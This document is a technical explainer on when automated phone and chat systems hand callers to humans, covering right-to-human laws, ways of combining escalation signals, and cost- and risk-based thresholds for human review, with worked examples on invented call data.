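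Recognising a request for a person helps only if the system then completes the transfer. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes how Amy Pollick asked PayPal for help after hackers emptied her account. The company's chatbot offered to connect her to a person, and she typed "Yes". It repeated the offer word for word four times. A rule that checked for repeated system messages would have caught the loop.

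Some laws require companies to act on requests for a person. The broadest in force in 2026 is Spain's Law 10/2025, which took effect on 28 December 2025. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, water and transport. Article 8 of the text published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2025) requires these companies to let customers dealing with a chatbot or answering machine ask for a person at any point. Companies must answer 95% of these requests in under three minutes on average. These requirements make it hard to use a rule that waits for a second request.

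But companies have twelve months to adapt, so customers may not see the full effect until the end of December 2026. Phone companies have a weaker duty and may use automated systems as long as customers can eventually reach a person.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023), which has applied since 19 June 2026, gives customers in the European Union a narrower right for financial services bought at a distance, such as online or by phone. According to Recital 40 of the text published by the Council of the European Union (2023), customers who get their explanations from a chatbot or similar tool should always be able to reach a person before signing a contract, free of charge and during business hours. After signing, they should have this right only in justified cases, such as major difficulties. Member states implement the directive through their own laws. Mason Hayes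 & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) describes Ireland's version, which lets customers ask for a person instead of an AI chatbot.

The EU had no general right of this kind as of June 2025, according to LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025). Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right to human intervention, but only when a machine makes a significant decision about them. Elliott points out that a right to have somebody review a decision does not help a customer who just needs to talk to someone.

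California's Right to Human Customer Service Act goes further but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that businesses will have to try to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Faisal, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*, 2026). In 2024, the US government promised a rule letting customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but according to Elliott, officials never wrote it.

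These laws protect customers who contact a company or buy something from it. They probably don't cover a health authority that phones people in quarantine, so the designers of a system like CareCall would have to decide for themselves whether to include this trigger. It is easy to add, and a request for a nurse is usually the clearest sign any detector will get that someone needs one.

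## Combining the three signals into one decision

A request for a nurse can justify escalation on its own, but most signs of trouble are weaker. A low softmax value, two extra turns or a mixed reply may each be harmless, so a system that records all three needs a way to combine them into one decision. Lee and colleagues did not publish CareCall's formula. The table shows four common methods.

| Method | When the system escalates | Data the designers need |
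|---|---|---|
| Any trigger | At least one trigger fires | A threshold for each signal |
| Two of three | At least two triggers fire | The same, and ideally a count of how often triggers fire together |
| Weighted score | The triggers' points reach a set total | Enough labelled calls to estimate how often each trigger is right |
| Trained model | The estimated chance of trouble passes a threshold | Many past calls, each labelled by whether it needed a person |

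A trained model can use raw values as well as yes-or-no triggers. It can treat a confidence of 0.55 as worse than 0.89, even though both are below a threshold of 0.90, and it can learn that a long call matters only when confidence is also low. But, as with CareCall's classifiers, training only on flagged calls would leave out the cases that the triggers missed.

### Four methods on 10,000 invented calls

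Suppose that 100 of 10,000 calls need a person. The confidence trigger catches 74% of them and fires on 7.3% of the other 9,900. The length trigger catches 30% and fires on 4% of the others, and the rules catch 40% and fire on 2%. Suppose also that the triggers err independently, so that among calls that need a person, and among calls that don't, one trigger firing doesn't change the chance that another fires.

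We can then multiply the rates. The chance that all three triggers miss a call that needs a person is 0.26 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 0.11, so flagging a call when any trigger fires catches 89 of the 100. The chance that none fires on a harmless call is 0.927 × 0.96 × 0.98, or about 0.87, so the same rule also flags about 1,270 harmless calls. The same arithmetic gives the number of calls for every combination of triggers.

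| Triggers that fired | Needed a person | Did not | Share that needed a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 8,634 | 0.1% |
| Length only | 5 | 360 | 1.3% |
| Rules only | 7 | 176 | 4% |
| Confidence only | 31 | 680 | 4% |
| Length and rules | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Confidence and length | 13 | 28 | 32% |
| Confidence and rules | 21 | 14 | 60% |
| All three | 9 | 1 | 94% |

In this table, the "any trigger" method escalates every row except the top one, while "two of three" escalates only the bottom four.

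| Method | Caught | Missed | False flags | Calls to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 74 | 26 | 723 | 797 |
| Any trigger | 89 | 11 | 1,266 | 1,355 |
| Two of three | 46 | 54 | 50 | 96 |
| Weighted score | 84 | 16 | 906 | 990 |

Nearly half of the calls that the "two of three" rule sends to reviewers need a person. But the rule misses more calls that need a person than the confidence trigger does alone, because it doesn't send the 31 that only low confidence flagged.

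If the triggers err independently, designers can calculate the right weight for each one in the weighted score as ln[c(1 − f) / (f(1 − c))], where c is the trigger's catch rate and f is the share of harmless calls on which it fires. This gives 3.6 for confidence, 3.5 for the rules and 2.3 for length, a ratio of roughly 3:3:2, so the triggers can score 3, 3 and 2 points. With a threshold of 3 points, the system escalates a call for low confidence or a broken rule, but never for length alone. Compared with escalating on any trigger, this misses 5 more cases but sends reviewers about 360 fewer false flags.

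A model trained only on these three yes-or-no triggers could do little better than the point score, because there are just eight combinations and the points already rank them in nearly the right order. To do much better, it would need the raw values or other information about the call.

### What overlapping errors do to each method

In practice, the three triggers are unlikely to err independently, so they tend to catch the same easy cases and miss the same hard ones. One mumbled answer can lower the classifier's confidence, lengthen the call by making the system repeat the question, and add to a rule's count of failed replies. A fluent answer that the recogniser mishears may set off none of the three.

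In the invented example, the confidence trigger misses 26 cases. If the triggers are independent, length and rules together catch 15 of them. Now suppose these 26 cases are hard for every trigger, so length catches only 10% of them and rules only 15%. The overall catch rates for length and rules can stay at 30% and 40% because both catch more of the cases that the confidence trigger already catches. "Any trigger" then catches only 6 of the 26, for a total of 80 cases instead of 89. Length and rules still add 543 false flags, so the number of false flags per extra case caught rises from about 36 to about 90.

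This kind of overlap slightly helps "two of three", which would catch about 51 cases instead of 46, but overlapping false flags hurt it. Suppose half of the length trigger's 396 false flags come from talkative people whose answers also have low confidence. "Two of three" would then raise about 210 false flags instead of 50. "Any trigger" would raise about 1,100 instead of 1,266, because many of the false flags fall on the same calls.

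A weighted score also becomes misleading because it counts the same evidence twice. With independent triggers, 32% of the calls flagged for both confidence and length needed a person. That figure falls to about 6% with the talkative callers, but the old weights would still imply 32%. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) examines this problem in debates between two language models. Combining evidence from both models and from different rounds made it easier to tell right answers from wrong, but the combined confidence was well calibrated only after a correction for the overlap.

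A signal may add little even if it measures something different from the others. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) tests ways to predict when a model's most common sampled answer will be wrong. Agreement among the samples scored about 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the model's uncertainty within a single answer scored about 0.42. Combining the two scored only 0.026 to 0.045 higher than agreement alone, depending on the model. The test had 198 questions, so any one of these gains could be due to chance.

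### Measuring a signal by removing it

Designers usually measure what a signal contributes by removing it and rerunning the system on the same labelled calls. For "any trigger", they can instead count the calls in ordinary review records that only that signal flagged. In the independent example, removing length would miss 5 more cases and avoid 360 false flags. Removing the rules would miss 7 more and avoid 176, and removing confidence would miss 31 more and avoid 680.

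By this measure, the rules contribute more than length does and require half as much review. A call flagged only for length has a 1.3% chance of needing a person, barely above the 1% for all calls, because neither of the other two triggers flagged it. It is still about ten times as likely to need a person as a call that no trigger flagged.

A fair comparison also has to keep the number of escalations the same. Younesi removed information about each action's risk from the system that passes difficult steps to a larger model, and the share of completed tasks rose from 82.7% to 86.5%. But the reduced system also passed on 18 of the 52 steps instead of 16. After Younesi adjusted its threshold to pass on 16, it completed 82.7% of the tasks, the same as the full system.

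Dropping the length trigger would likewise free reviewers from about 364 calls, and the designers could fill that time with more low-confidence calls by raising the confidence threshold. If those extra calls contained more than 5 cases, the service would be better off without the length trigger.

### How AT&T learned a combination from 4,692 calls

AT&T's problem predictor is an early example of a model trained to combine signals. AT&T trained it on calls from real customers. About a third of these calls were problematic, meaning that the customer hung up, the supervising agent took over or the system carried out the wrong task.

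Walker and colleagues described the calls with 53 features, 45 of which the system recorded automatically. The speech recogniser supplied the length of each reply in seconds and its number of words. The language classifier supplied its confidence in each of 15 possible tasks and the gap between the top two. The dialogue manager supplied running counts of turns, repeated prompts and confirmations. People added the other eight features by hand, including a correct transcript, to find out how well a predictor could do with perfect information.

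A program called RIPPER then learned from 3,825 of the calls, and the researchers tested the result on the other 867. RIPPER produces a list of if-then rules, which Walker and colleagues chose partly because people can read them. Here is one of the rules it learned for use after two exchanges, with the feature names put into words:

```
if   the system probably misinterpreted the second reply
and  it took that reply as a request to place a call
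and  the reply lasted at least 3.12 seconds
then the call is problematic
```

The system often mistook long replies for requests to place a call, and the rule reflects this weakness. Neither condition would be a good trigger alone, because many customers did want to place a call and many successful callers gave long replies. RIPPER's list flags a call if any one of its rules applies, but each rule can require several conditions at once. The list therefore combines the logic of "any trigger" and "two of three", and RIPPER chooses the conditions from the data.

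The table shows the percentage of test calls that different versions classified correctly.

| Information used | After one exchange | After two | Whole call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess success) | 67.1 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| Speech recogniser only | 66.7 | 75.9 | 85.6 |
| Language classifier only | 67.7 | 71.9 | 79.8 |
| Dialogue manager and history only | 65.5 | 74.5 | 82.6 |
| All automatic features | 70.1 | 78.1 | 87.0 |
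| Features not specific to AT&T's tasks, plus an estimate of whether each reply was understood | 69.2 | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| All automatic features, plus human labels of whether each reply was understood | 75.6 | 85.7 | 92.9 |

After two exchanges, the recogniser's features alone reached 75.9%, and adding all the other automatic features raised this by only 2.2 points, or about 19 of the 867 calls. The dialogue features, which include turn counts, did better alone than the classifier's confidence scores. Yet counts of turns and repeated prompts did not appear in the main rules RIPPER learned from the full set of features. Walker and colleagues suggest that two exchanges may be too few for such counts to mean much. The counts may also be redundant, since a repeated prompt usually follows a recognition failure that other features have already recorded.

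The quality of the information mattered more than the amount. Perfect knowledge of whether the system had understood each reply raised accuracy after two exchanges from 78.1% to 85.7%. An automatic estimate of whether it had understood raised accuracy to only 79.2%, a gain that could be due to chance. When the whole call was used, the estimate lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 84.9%.

After a second exchange, the version with this estimate and all the automatic features had higher recall for problematic calls (49.5%, up from 31.6%) and higher precision (79.7%, up from 56.6%). In 1,000 calls, 330 of them problematic, it would flag about 184 after one exchange, 80 of them needlessly. After two exchanges, it would flag about 205, 42 of them needlessly, and catch about 59 more of the problematic calls. But 23% of the calls lasted only two exchanges, so a transfer at that point would come at the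 very end of those calls.

This method depended on problems being common. The training calls included roughly 1,260 problematic ones. If only 1% of calls needed a person, the same number of calls would include about 38, and the designers would have to collect about 126,000 calls to get as many problematic ones as AT&T had. The labels were also imperfect. Walker and colleagues note that a caller may hang up for a reason unrelated to the system, such as a child starting to cry.

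Newer systems have better signals to combine, but the model that combines them can still be simple. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (*LLM Performance Predictors*, 2026) study a language model that checks online content against a platform's rules and sends doubtful cases to human moderators. They train a second model to predict whether each verdict is correct. Its inputs include the top softmax value, the margin, the entropy and the language model's stated confidence. Because these inputs overlap heavily, the researchers use ridge regression, a weighted score that penalises large weights, so that no signal gets an extreme weight just because it resembles another.

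The language model can also answer that the evidence is inconclusive or that the rules do not cover the case. The researchers use these answers both as signals and to decide what happens next. Cases with unclear evidence go to a senior moderator, while a gap in the rules prompts someone to update them. Combining the signals gave a better balance between accuracy and cost than the single measures of uncertainty the researchers compared it with. A phone service could similarly distinguish calls where the caller was unclear from calls the script doesn't cover.

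### Choosing the moment for a live transfer

The AT&T predictor made its early decisions at two fixed points. In *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained a model to decide after every message whether a chat should go to a person. They collected 7,500 customer-service chats about clothing and makeup from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Experts marked a message as "transferable" if the customer asked for a person, received a poor answer or expressed negative emotion. They could also mark messages in which either side repeated itself.

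The model combines the difficulty of each message (including its length and any rare words), its similarity to earlier messages and its emotional tone. Its F1 score on the clothing chats was 67.2%, compared with 61.8% for the best existing method. The score fell to 66.1% without emotional tone, 65.3% without difficulty and 63.7% without similarity. Similarity was also the most useful of the three signals in the makeup chats.

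In one chat, a customer asks several times how a buy-two-get-one-free offer works, and the chatbot replies with a long list of promotions. The model flags this reply, which is the seventh message in the chat. The best existing method flags nothing until the tenth message, and in the twelfth the customer asks whether there is a human there.

F1 treats a transfer one message early as a complete error, although a customer would hardly mind. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a score called Golden Transfer within Tolerance. If the model flags message p and the nearest message that called for a transfer is q, the flag scores

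e^(−w(p − q)² / (2T²))

Here T sets the tolerance and w is normally 1. A flag on the right message scores 1. A flag one message early scores 0.61 with a tolerance of 1, 0.88 with a tolerance of 2 and 0.95 with a tolerance of 3. A chat's score is the average over its flags. A chat that needed no transfer scores 1 if the model raised no flags and 0 if it raised any. A chat that needed a transfer scores 0 if the model raised no flags.

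A setting called λ, between −1 and 1, makes early and late transfers count differently. The value of w becomes 1/(1 + λ) for an early flag and 1/(1 − λ) for a late one. With λ at 0.5 and a tolerance of 2, a flag one message early scores 0.92 and a flag one message late scores 0.78. A positive λ suits a service that cares more about its customers' patience than its staff's time. A negative λ suits a service that is short of staff.

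The score is a flawed measure for live transfer, because only the first flag matters once a person has taken over. Suppose a customer needs help at message 7 and the model flags messages 3 and 7. With a tolerance of 1, the chat scores about 0.5, the average of almost 0 for the first flag and 1 for the second. But a live system would have transferred the customer at message 3, before the model could raise the correct flag. An unusually high share of the chats, more than 92%, also contained a message that called for a transfer, so a model tested on them has had little chance to raise false flags in chats that needed no transfer.

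A follow-up by Liu, Song and colleagues (2021), *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, reports that customer ratings of Taobao chats tended to be lower the later the messages that called for a transfer appeared. This doesn't prove that earlier transfers would raise satisfaction, because customers who are unhappy at the end of a chat are likely to rate it badly whatever happened before.

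Labelling every message is expensive, and newer work avoids it. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, train a small monitor using only the final outcome of each conversation. One part estimates the risk of failure from the conversation so far, and another learns which turns tend to reveal it. A separate policy then decides whether to raise an alert or wait. Operators can make it wait longer or raise alerts sooner by changing one number, without retraining it.

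At its most accurate setting, the monitor was right about 87.4% of customer-support conversations, about the same as a large language model that estimated the risk after every turn (87.2%). On appointment-booking dialogues, the monitor was more accurate than the language model (80.8% against 72.7%).

Baidya and colleagues also used three language models to rate how relevant each turn was to the eventual failure. In the five datasets, only 5% to 11% of turns in failed conversations were highly relevant, and the first of these came on average 59% to 84% of the way through. The models had access to how each conversation ended, so these figures only roughly indicate what a live system could have noticed. Still, they suggest a limit on early transfer that no method of combining signals can remove, because a call that later fails may show no visible problem by the second exchange.

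### Cheap checks first, costly checks in doubtful cases

Some useful checks, such as having a large language model read the whole conversation, are too slow or expensive to run on every call. A staged design, also called a cascade, runs fast, cheap checks on every call and the slower or more expensive ones only on calls where the first results are uncertain.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a text-grading cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts the cheap model's verdict if the score is above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and sends only the texts with scores in between to a large language model. This reportedly cut costs by 70% to 80% and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

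Younesi's system has a similar middle band. It first checks signals that take little compute, such as token probabilities and whether the proposed action has the right format. If the estimated chance of failure is low, the small model acts. If the estimate is in the middle band, the system generates several more proposals and checks whether they agree, and it may let the small model revise its answer once. If the estimate is high, the system sends the step straight to the larger model. The thresholds are stricter for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files.

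*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives a formula for the average cost of this kind of review:

cost per item = cheap check + (share escalated × costly check)

Suppose a phone service uses "any trigger" as its cheap check, at $0.001 a call, and has a language model read the flagged calls at $0.02 each. In the independent example, the triggers flag 13.6% of calls, so the average cost is about $0.0037 a call, or $37 for 10,000 calls. Having the language model read all 10,000 would cost $200.

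The larger saving is in staff time. If the language model passed on 95% of the flagged calls that needed a person and 20% of the others, reviewers would receive about 85 real cases and 253 false flags. They would read 338 calls instead of 1,355, but the service would miss about 15 cases instead of 11. The model cannot recover the original 11 because the triggers did not send it those calls.

These figures assume that the language model is as reliable on flagged calls as on other calls. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found reason to doubt this. They tested two cheap models that choose from fixed answers and give a confidence for each. The models graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded. Large language models did the same grading at 16 to 357 times the cost.

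The researchers took 84 of the most confident errors made by Jev, a cheap model, and checked how three large models had graded the same items. The large models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Cascades that started with Jev often saved money, but none beat the best single model's accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

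A cascade can be more accurate than its second stage alone only when the first stage gets some answers right that the second would get wrong. *When to Call an LLM* reports such a case. On one set of conversations, the first-stage emotion classifier was better late in a dialogue, and the second-stage language model was better near the beginning. Together they had an F1 score of 0.620, compared with 0.595 for the classifier and 0.536 for the language model alone. The combination also scored highest on the other two datasets, but on one of them the gain could easily be chance, and the researchers picked the best threshold using the test data. The classifier was trained on thousands of examples from each large dataset, which may have given it knowledge that the language model lacked.

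For a phone service, the more compute-intensive check should therefore use information that the simpler one did not have. A language model that reads the same transcript will probably repeat an error caused by a misrecognised word, but a second recogniser working from the recording might recognise the word correctly.

Speed also matters if the check happens during the call. Baidya and colleagues' small monitor took about 0.04 seconds per decision on the dialogue datasets, while GPT-5.2 took about 3 to 3.5 seconds. A pause that long after every answer would make some callers think the line had gone dead, but a service might accept it after the few answers that the faster checks left uncertain.

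## Choosing thresholds: review cost against missed cases

Designers have to choose the threshold at which a system sends a call to a human reviewer, however the system combines its signals. They can balance review work against missed errors by putting a price on each, by starting from the number of calls their staff can review, or by capping the error rate among unreviewed calls.

### The cost rule

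Let p be the probability that a recorded answer is right. If the system accepts the answer, the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of an error. If it escalates the call, the cost is that of a review. Escalating is cheaper when

review cost < (1 − p) × error cost

which is the same as

p < 1 − (review cost / error cost)

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 1 − 2/100, or 0.98. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a service doesn't need exact prices if it knows an error costs about 50 times as much as a review.

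Engineers call a classifier's ability to withhold an answer the reject option. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit the cost model to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow (not the Chow who described the Sydney calls). Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restated Chow's rule the same year and derived a limit on the reviewers' workload. With a threshold of 0.98, the classifier's answer on every reviewed call has at least a 2% chance of being wrong. If 1% of all its answers are wrong, reviewers can receive at most 1% / 2%, or half, of the calls. In general, the share of calls reviewed cannot exceed the overall error rate divided by 1 minus the threshold.

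The rule assumes that confidence is calibrated, that costs are the same for every call and that the reviewer is always right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show in *Act or Escalate?* that if confidence is too high by a constant amount, the effective threshold is too low by the same amount. For example, a threshold of 0.98 on scores that are 0.03 too high is effectively 0.95. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer.

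Shaikh adjusts the rule for reviewers who make mistakes. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the threshold becomes q − (review cost / error cost). For a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.93, because that reviewer may make a fairly safe answer worse.

That formula treats all of the reviewer's errors as equally costly, but in symptom checks, a nurse who wrongly suspects a fever usually does little harm. Suppose nurses recognise 90% of the missed symptoms in the calls they review, and their false alarms cost nothing. A review then pays for itself when 0.90 × (1 − p) × $100 is more than $2, so the threshold falls only from 0.98 to about 0.978.

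### Why the threshold belongs on the probability of symptoms

A system that asks about symptoms can miss a symptom or record one that isn't there. Missing one is usually much worse, but top softmax confidence doesn't distinguish between these errors, because a confidence of 0.90 can be for either answer. When one error is worse than the other, the threshold should be on the probability that the person has symptoms.

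Under the general rule set out by Franc and colleagues, the system works out the expected cost of each answer it could record and picks the cheapest, but escalates the call if that answer costs more than a review. Suppose a missed symptom costs $100, a false alarm costs $10 (perhaps for an unnecessary test) and a review costs $2. If the probability of symptoms is s, recording "no symptom" costs 100 × s on average, and recording "symptom" costs 10 × (1 − s). A review is cheaper than both when s is between 0.02 and 0.80.

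No single threshold on top confidence gives the same result. A threshold of 0.98 would also send reviewers every call with a symptom probability between 0.80 and 0.98, where recording the symptom costs less than checking it. A threshold of 0.80 would leave out every call with a probability between 0.02 and 0.20, which are the calls most likely to involve a costly missed symptom.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, simulated this kind of two-threshold design with 10,000 cases at a time, assuming calibrated scores and perfect reviewers. Lowering the lower threshold found more of the true positives, while moving the upper one made little difference. They attribute the upper threshold's small effect to scores that cluster near 0 and 1, but it also follows from how they counted true positives. Any true positive above the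 lower threshold counts as found, whether a person or the software labels it, so the upper threshold can only change the number of false alarms.

CareCall didn't need an upper threshold, because public servants received every call with a recognised symptom. The only choice left was which "no symptom" calls to send them as well. For those calls, the probability of symptoms is 1 minus the confidence, so a threshold on either can select the same calls.

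### Ten thousand calls recorded as "no symptoms"

Suppose a system records "no symptoms" for 10,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them. This invented table sorts the calls by confidence.

| Confidence | Calls | Wrong | Share wrong | Reviews per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 5 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 600 | 34 | 5.7% | 18 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 1,200 | 18 | 1.5% | 67 |
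| At least 0.99 | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Missed cases get harder to find as confidence rises. Reviewers who start with the lowest-confidence calls find one missed case in every five logs, but they have to read 1,000 logs to find one among the highest-confidence calls.

With a review at $2 and a miss at $100, reviewing a group of calls is worthwhile if it turns up at least one case in every 50. The totals for different thresholds are:

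| Threshold | Reviews | Cost of reviews | Missed cases | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | $0 | 100 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.80 | 200 | $400 | 60 | $6,000 | $6,400 |
| 0.95 | 800 | $1,600 | 26 | $2,600 | $4,200 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | $4,000 | 8 | $800 | $4,800 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | $20,000 | 0 | $0 | $20,000 |

The cheapest threshold in the table is 0.95, although the cost rule gives 0.98. They differ because the table groups all 1,200 calls between 0.95 and 0.99 together. Suppose 300 of these calls have a confidence below 0.98 and contain 9 of the errors, while the other 900 contain the remaining 9. The 300 are worth reviewing (one error per 33 calls), but the 900 are not (one per 100). A threshold of 0.98 would then lead to 1,100 reviews and 17 missed cases, for a total cost of $3,900.

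A rough price range for a missed symptom may be enough to choose a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 costs $1,200 in reviews and finds 34 more cases, or about $35 each. Raising it to 0.99 costs about $133 for each additional case. Of the thresholds in the table, 0.95 therefore has the lowest total cost of reviews and missed cases if a missed symptom is priced between $35 and $133.

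Reviewing the last 8,000 calls costs $2,000 per case found. If missing a case costs more than that, as it might for someone recovering from major surgery, the cheapest policy is to review every call. The software would then save the staff little work, and the designers would do better to improve the classifier than to adjust its threshold.

### A fixed review budget

Some services know how many calls their staff can review but not how serious a missed case is. They can sort the calls by confidence score and review them from the lowest score up until the time runs out. Because only the order matters, the scores don't need to be calibrated. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) formalises this approach for answers from language models and breaks ties at random.

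If the staff in the example could read 500 logs, they would take the 200 calls below 0.80 and the 300 lowest-scoring calls in the next group. This is easy once the day's calls have ended. A live system has to decide about each caller before later calls are scored, so it needs a threshold estimated from earlier days.

A fixed review budget keeps the workload steady, but the catch rate can change. Suppose the number of calls doubles during an outbreak and staff can still read only 800 logs. They would read the 400 calls below 0.80 and a third of the 1,200 calls in the next group. If the errors in that group were evenly spread, they would find about 103 of the 200 wrong answers, or 51%, compared with 74% before the outbreak. Keeping the threshold at 0.95 would keep the catch rate at 74%, but staff would have 1,600 logs to read and their backlog would grow.

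Setting a review budget also implies a price for errors. Franc and colleagues prove that the cost rule, a limit on reviews and a cap on errors all lead to the same kind of decision, in which a call is escalated when the expected cost of accepting its answer passes a threshold. If a budget puts the confidence threshold at 0.95 and confidence is calibrated, a call at the threshold has about a 5% chance of being wrong. Reviewing that call breaks even if an error costs 20 times as much as a review, or $40 in this example. Managers who think a missed symptom costs more than that should pay for more reviews.

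Calls also differ in how long they take to review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests that services can set the review budget in reviewer-hours instead of a number of cases. Reviewing the least confident calls first may then no longer be best. A transcript that takes one minute to read and has a 4% chance of containing a missed symptom should come before a recording that takes three minutes and has a 6% chance, because reviewers would find twice as many cases per hour with such transcripts.

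*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance of an error, the harm it would do, the cost of checking and whether a reviewer could correct it. A reviewer who sees only the transcript, for example, can't tell that the recogniser turned "do" into "don't". In a benchmark where reviewers could check 20% of the answers, ranking by all four factors reduced exposure to wrong answers by almost the same amount as ranking by the chance of error alone. The four-factor ranking did better on another measure of the risk left after review, but this depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers could fix.

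In a quarantine service, age would be an obvious way to estimate the harm from a missed case. Reviewers could reasonably check an 80-year-old's call with a 2% chance of a missed fever before a 20-year-old's call with a 4% chance.

### A cap on errors among unreviewed calls

A health authority might instead require that no more than 0.3% of the unreviewed "no symptoms" calls be wrong. In the example, a threshold of 0.95 leaves 26 errors in 9,200 unreviewed calls, or 0.28%, which appears to meet the cap. But this rate comes from the same calls the designers used to choose the threshold, so the rate on new calls may be higher.

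Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a procedure that allows for luck. The designers choose a target error rate and a small probability δ (delta) that the guarantee will fail. They also need a set of calls whose correct answers they know. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the labelled calls by confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle of the list and count the errors among the calls above it.
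3. Find the highest true error rate that would still have a small, fixed chance of producing so few errors.
4. If that rate is below the target, try a lower threshold. If not, try a higher one. Repeat, halving the range each time.

For step 3, suppose n calls lie above the threshold and k of them are wrong. The bound is the error rate b at which the binomial probability of k or fewer errors in n calls equals δ divided by the number of thresholds tried. The division is necessary because each additional threshold tried is another chance for the bound to fall below the true error rate by luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among accepted calls is no higher than the bound.

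In the example, with δ at 5%, the procedure would try 14 thresholds because 10,000 calls can be halved about 14 times. The table gives the bound at four possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Unreviewed calls | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9,800 | 60 | 0.61% | 0.86% |
| 0.95 | 9,200 | 26 | 0.28% | 0.47% |
| 0.98 | 8,900 | 17 | 0.19% | 0.35% |
| 0.99 | 8,000 | 8 | 0.10% | 0.24% |

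Guaranteeing 0.3% would require a threshold somewhere between 0.98 and 0.99, so staff would review between 1,100 and 2,000 calls instead of 800.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on images with δ at 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, their network was right 93.5% of the time. When they asked for an error rate of at most 1%, it accepted 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. ImageNet, with 1,000 categories, was much harder. A stronger network could accept only 26% of its images with a guaranteed error rate of at most 2%. The error rate on test images stayed within the bound in every experiment they report.

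The guarantee holds even if confidence ranks answers badly, but then the system has to reject far more of them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share that any method must escalate when the overall error rate μ is above the cap α:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

For an overall error rate of 1% and a cap of 0.3%, this is 0.7%, or about 70 of the 10,000 calls. A system could reach that number only if its 70 least confident answers were all wrong. The gap between 70 and more than 1,100 is due partly to imperfect ranking and partly to the margin for luck.

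Like accuracy, a cap on the error rate can sound stricter than it is when symptoms are rare, since 99% of the records in the example would be correct without any reviews. A limit on the share of all calls that are both unreviewed and wrong can be weaker still. If a system handled 10% of calls by itself and got half of them wrong, only 5% of all calls would count toward the limit. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) warns about such limits in software that sorts security alerts. It also proves that a threshold can only move a classifier's errors between automated decisions, human reviewers and answers too vague to count as wrong.

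### Conformal risk control and the catch rate

A health authority that cares about missed cases could set a limit on the miss rate, which is 1 minus the catch rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, provide a simple method. The designers collect n past calls that needed a person and find the lowest threshold at which

(missed cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the allowed miss rate

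The added 1 stands for the next call, which the method assumes the system will miss. With the 100 wrong records in the example and an allowed miss rate of 10%, the system can leave at most 9 unreviewed. A threshold of 0.99 passes because it leaves 8, and (8 + 1)/101 is 8.9%. A threshold of 0.98 leaves 17 and fails.

Few services have 100 known misses. For an allowed miss rate of 10%, the method needs at least nine cases. If there are exactly nine, the system must catch them all. With fewer than nine, no threshold satisfies the formula, and the service has to review everything.

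The guarantee applies to the average over many possible sets of past calls, so any one threshold may still not be good enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit the share of each growth that software missed in images of the gut to 10%. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so a large minority of the splits must have gone over 10%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee is stricter because it limits the chance of choosing a bad threshold.

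The method also requires that sending more calls to reviewers never increases the measured loss. Missed cases meet this condition, but the error rate among unreviewed calls doesn't. If 2 of 100 unreviewed calls are wrong and staff review 20 of the correct ones, the error rate among the remaining 80 rises from 2% to 2.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can fail by a wide margin when this condition isn't met.

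*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to error rates of this kind by adding a correction that depends on how much the chosen threshold changes when one labelled example is added or removed. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%, the correction was only 0.6 percentage points, and it raised accuracy on accepted images from just below the target to just above it. An older method with a high-probability guarantee accepted fewer images.

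### When changing data breaks the guarantees

Both kinds of guarantee assume that future calls resemble the labelled ones. A new virus variant with different symptoms, a reworded question or an updated speech recogniser could break this assumption. Retraining the classifier changes its confidence scores, so a threshold chosen for the old version has no guarantee for the new one.

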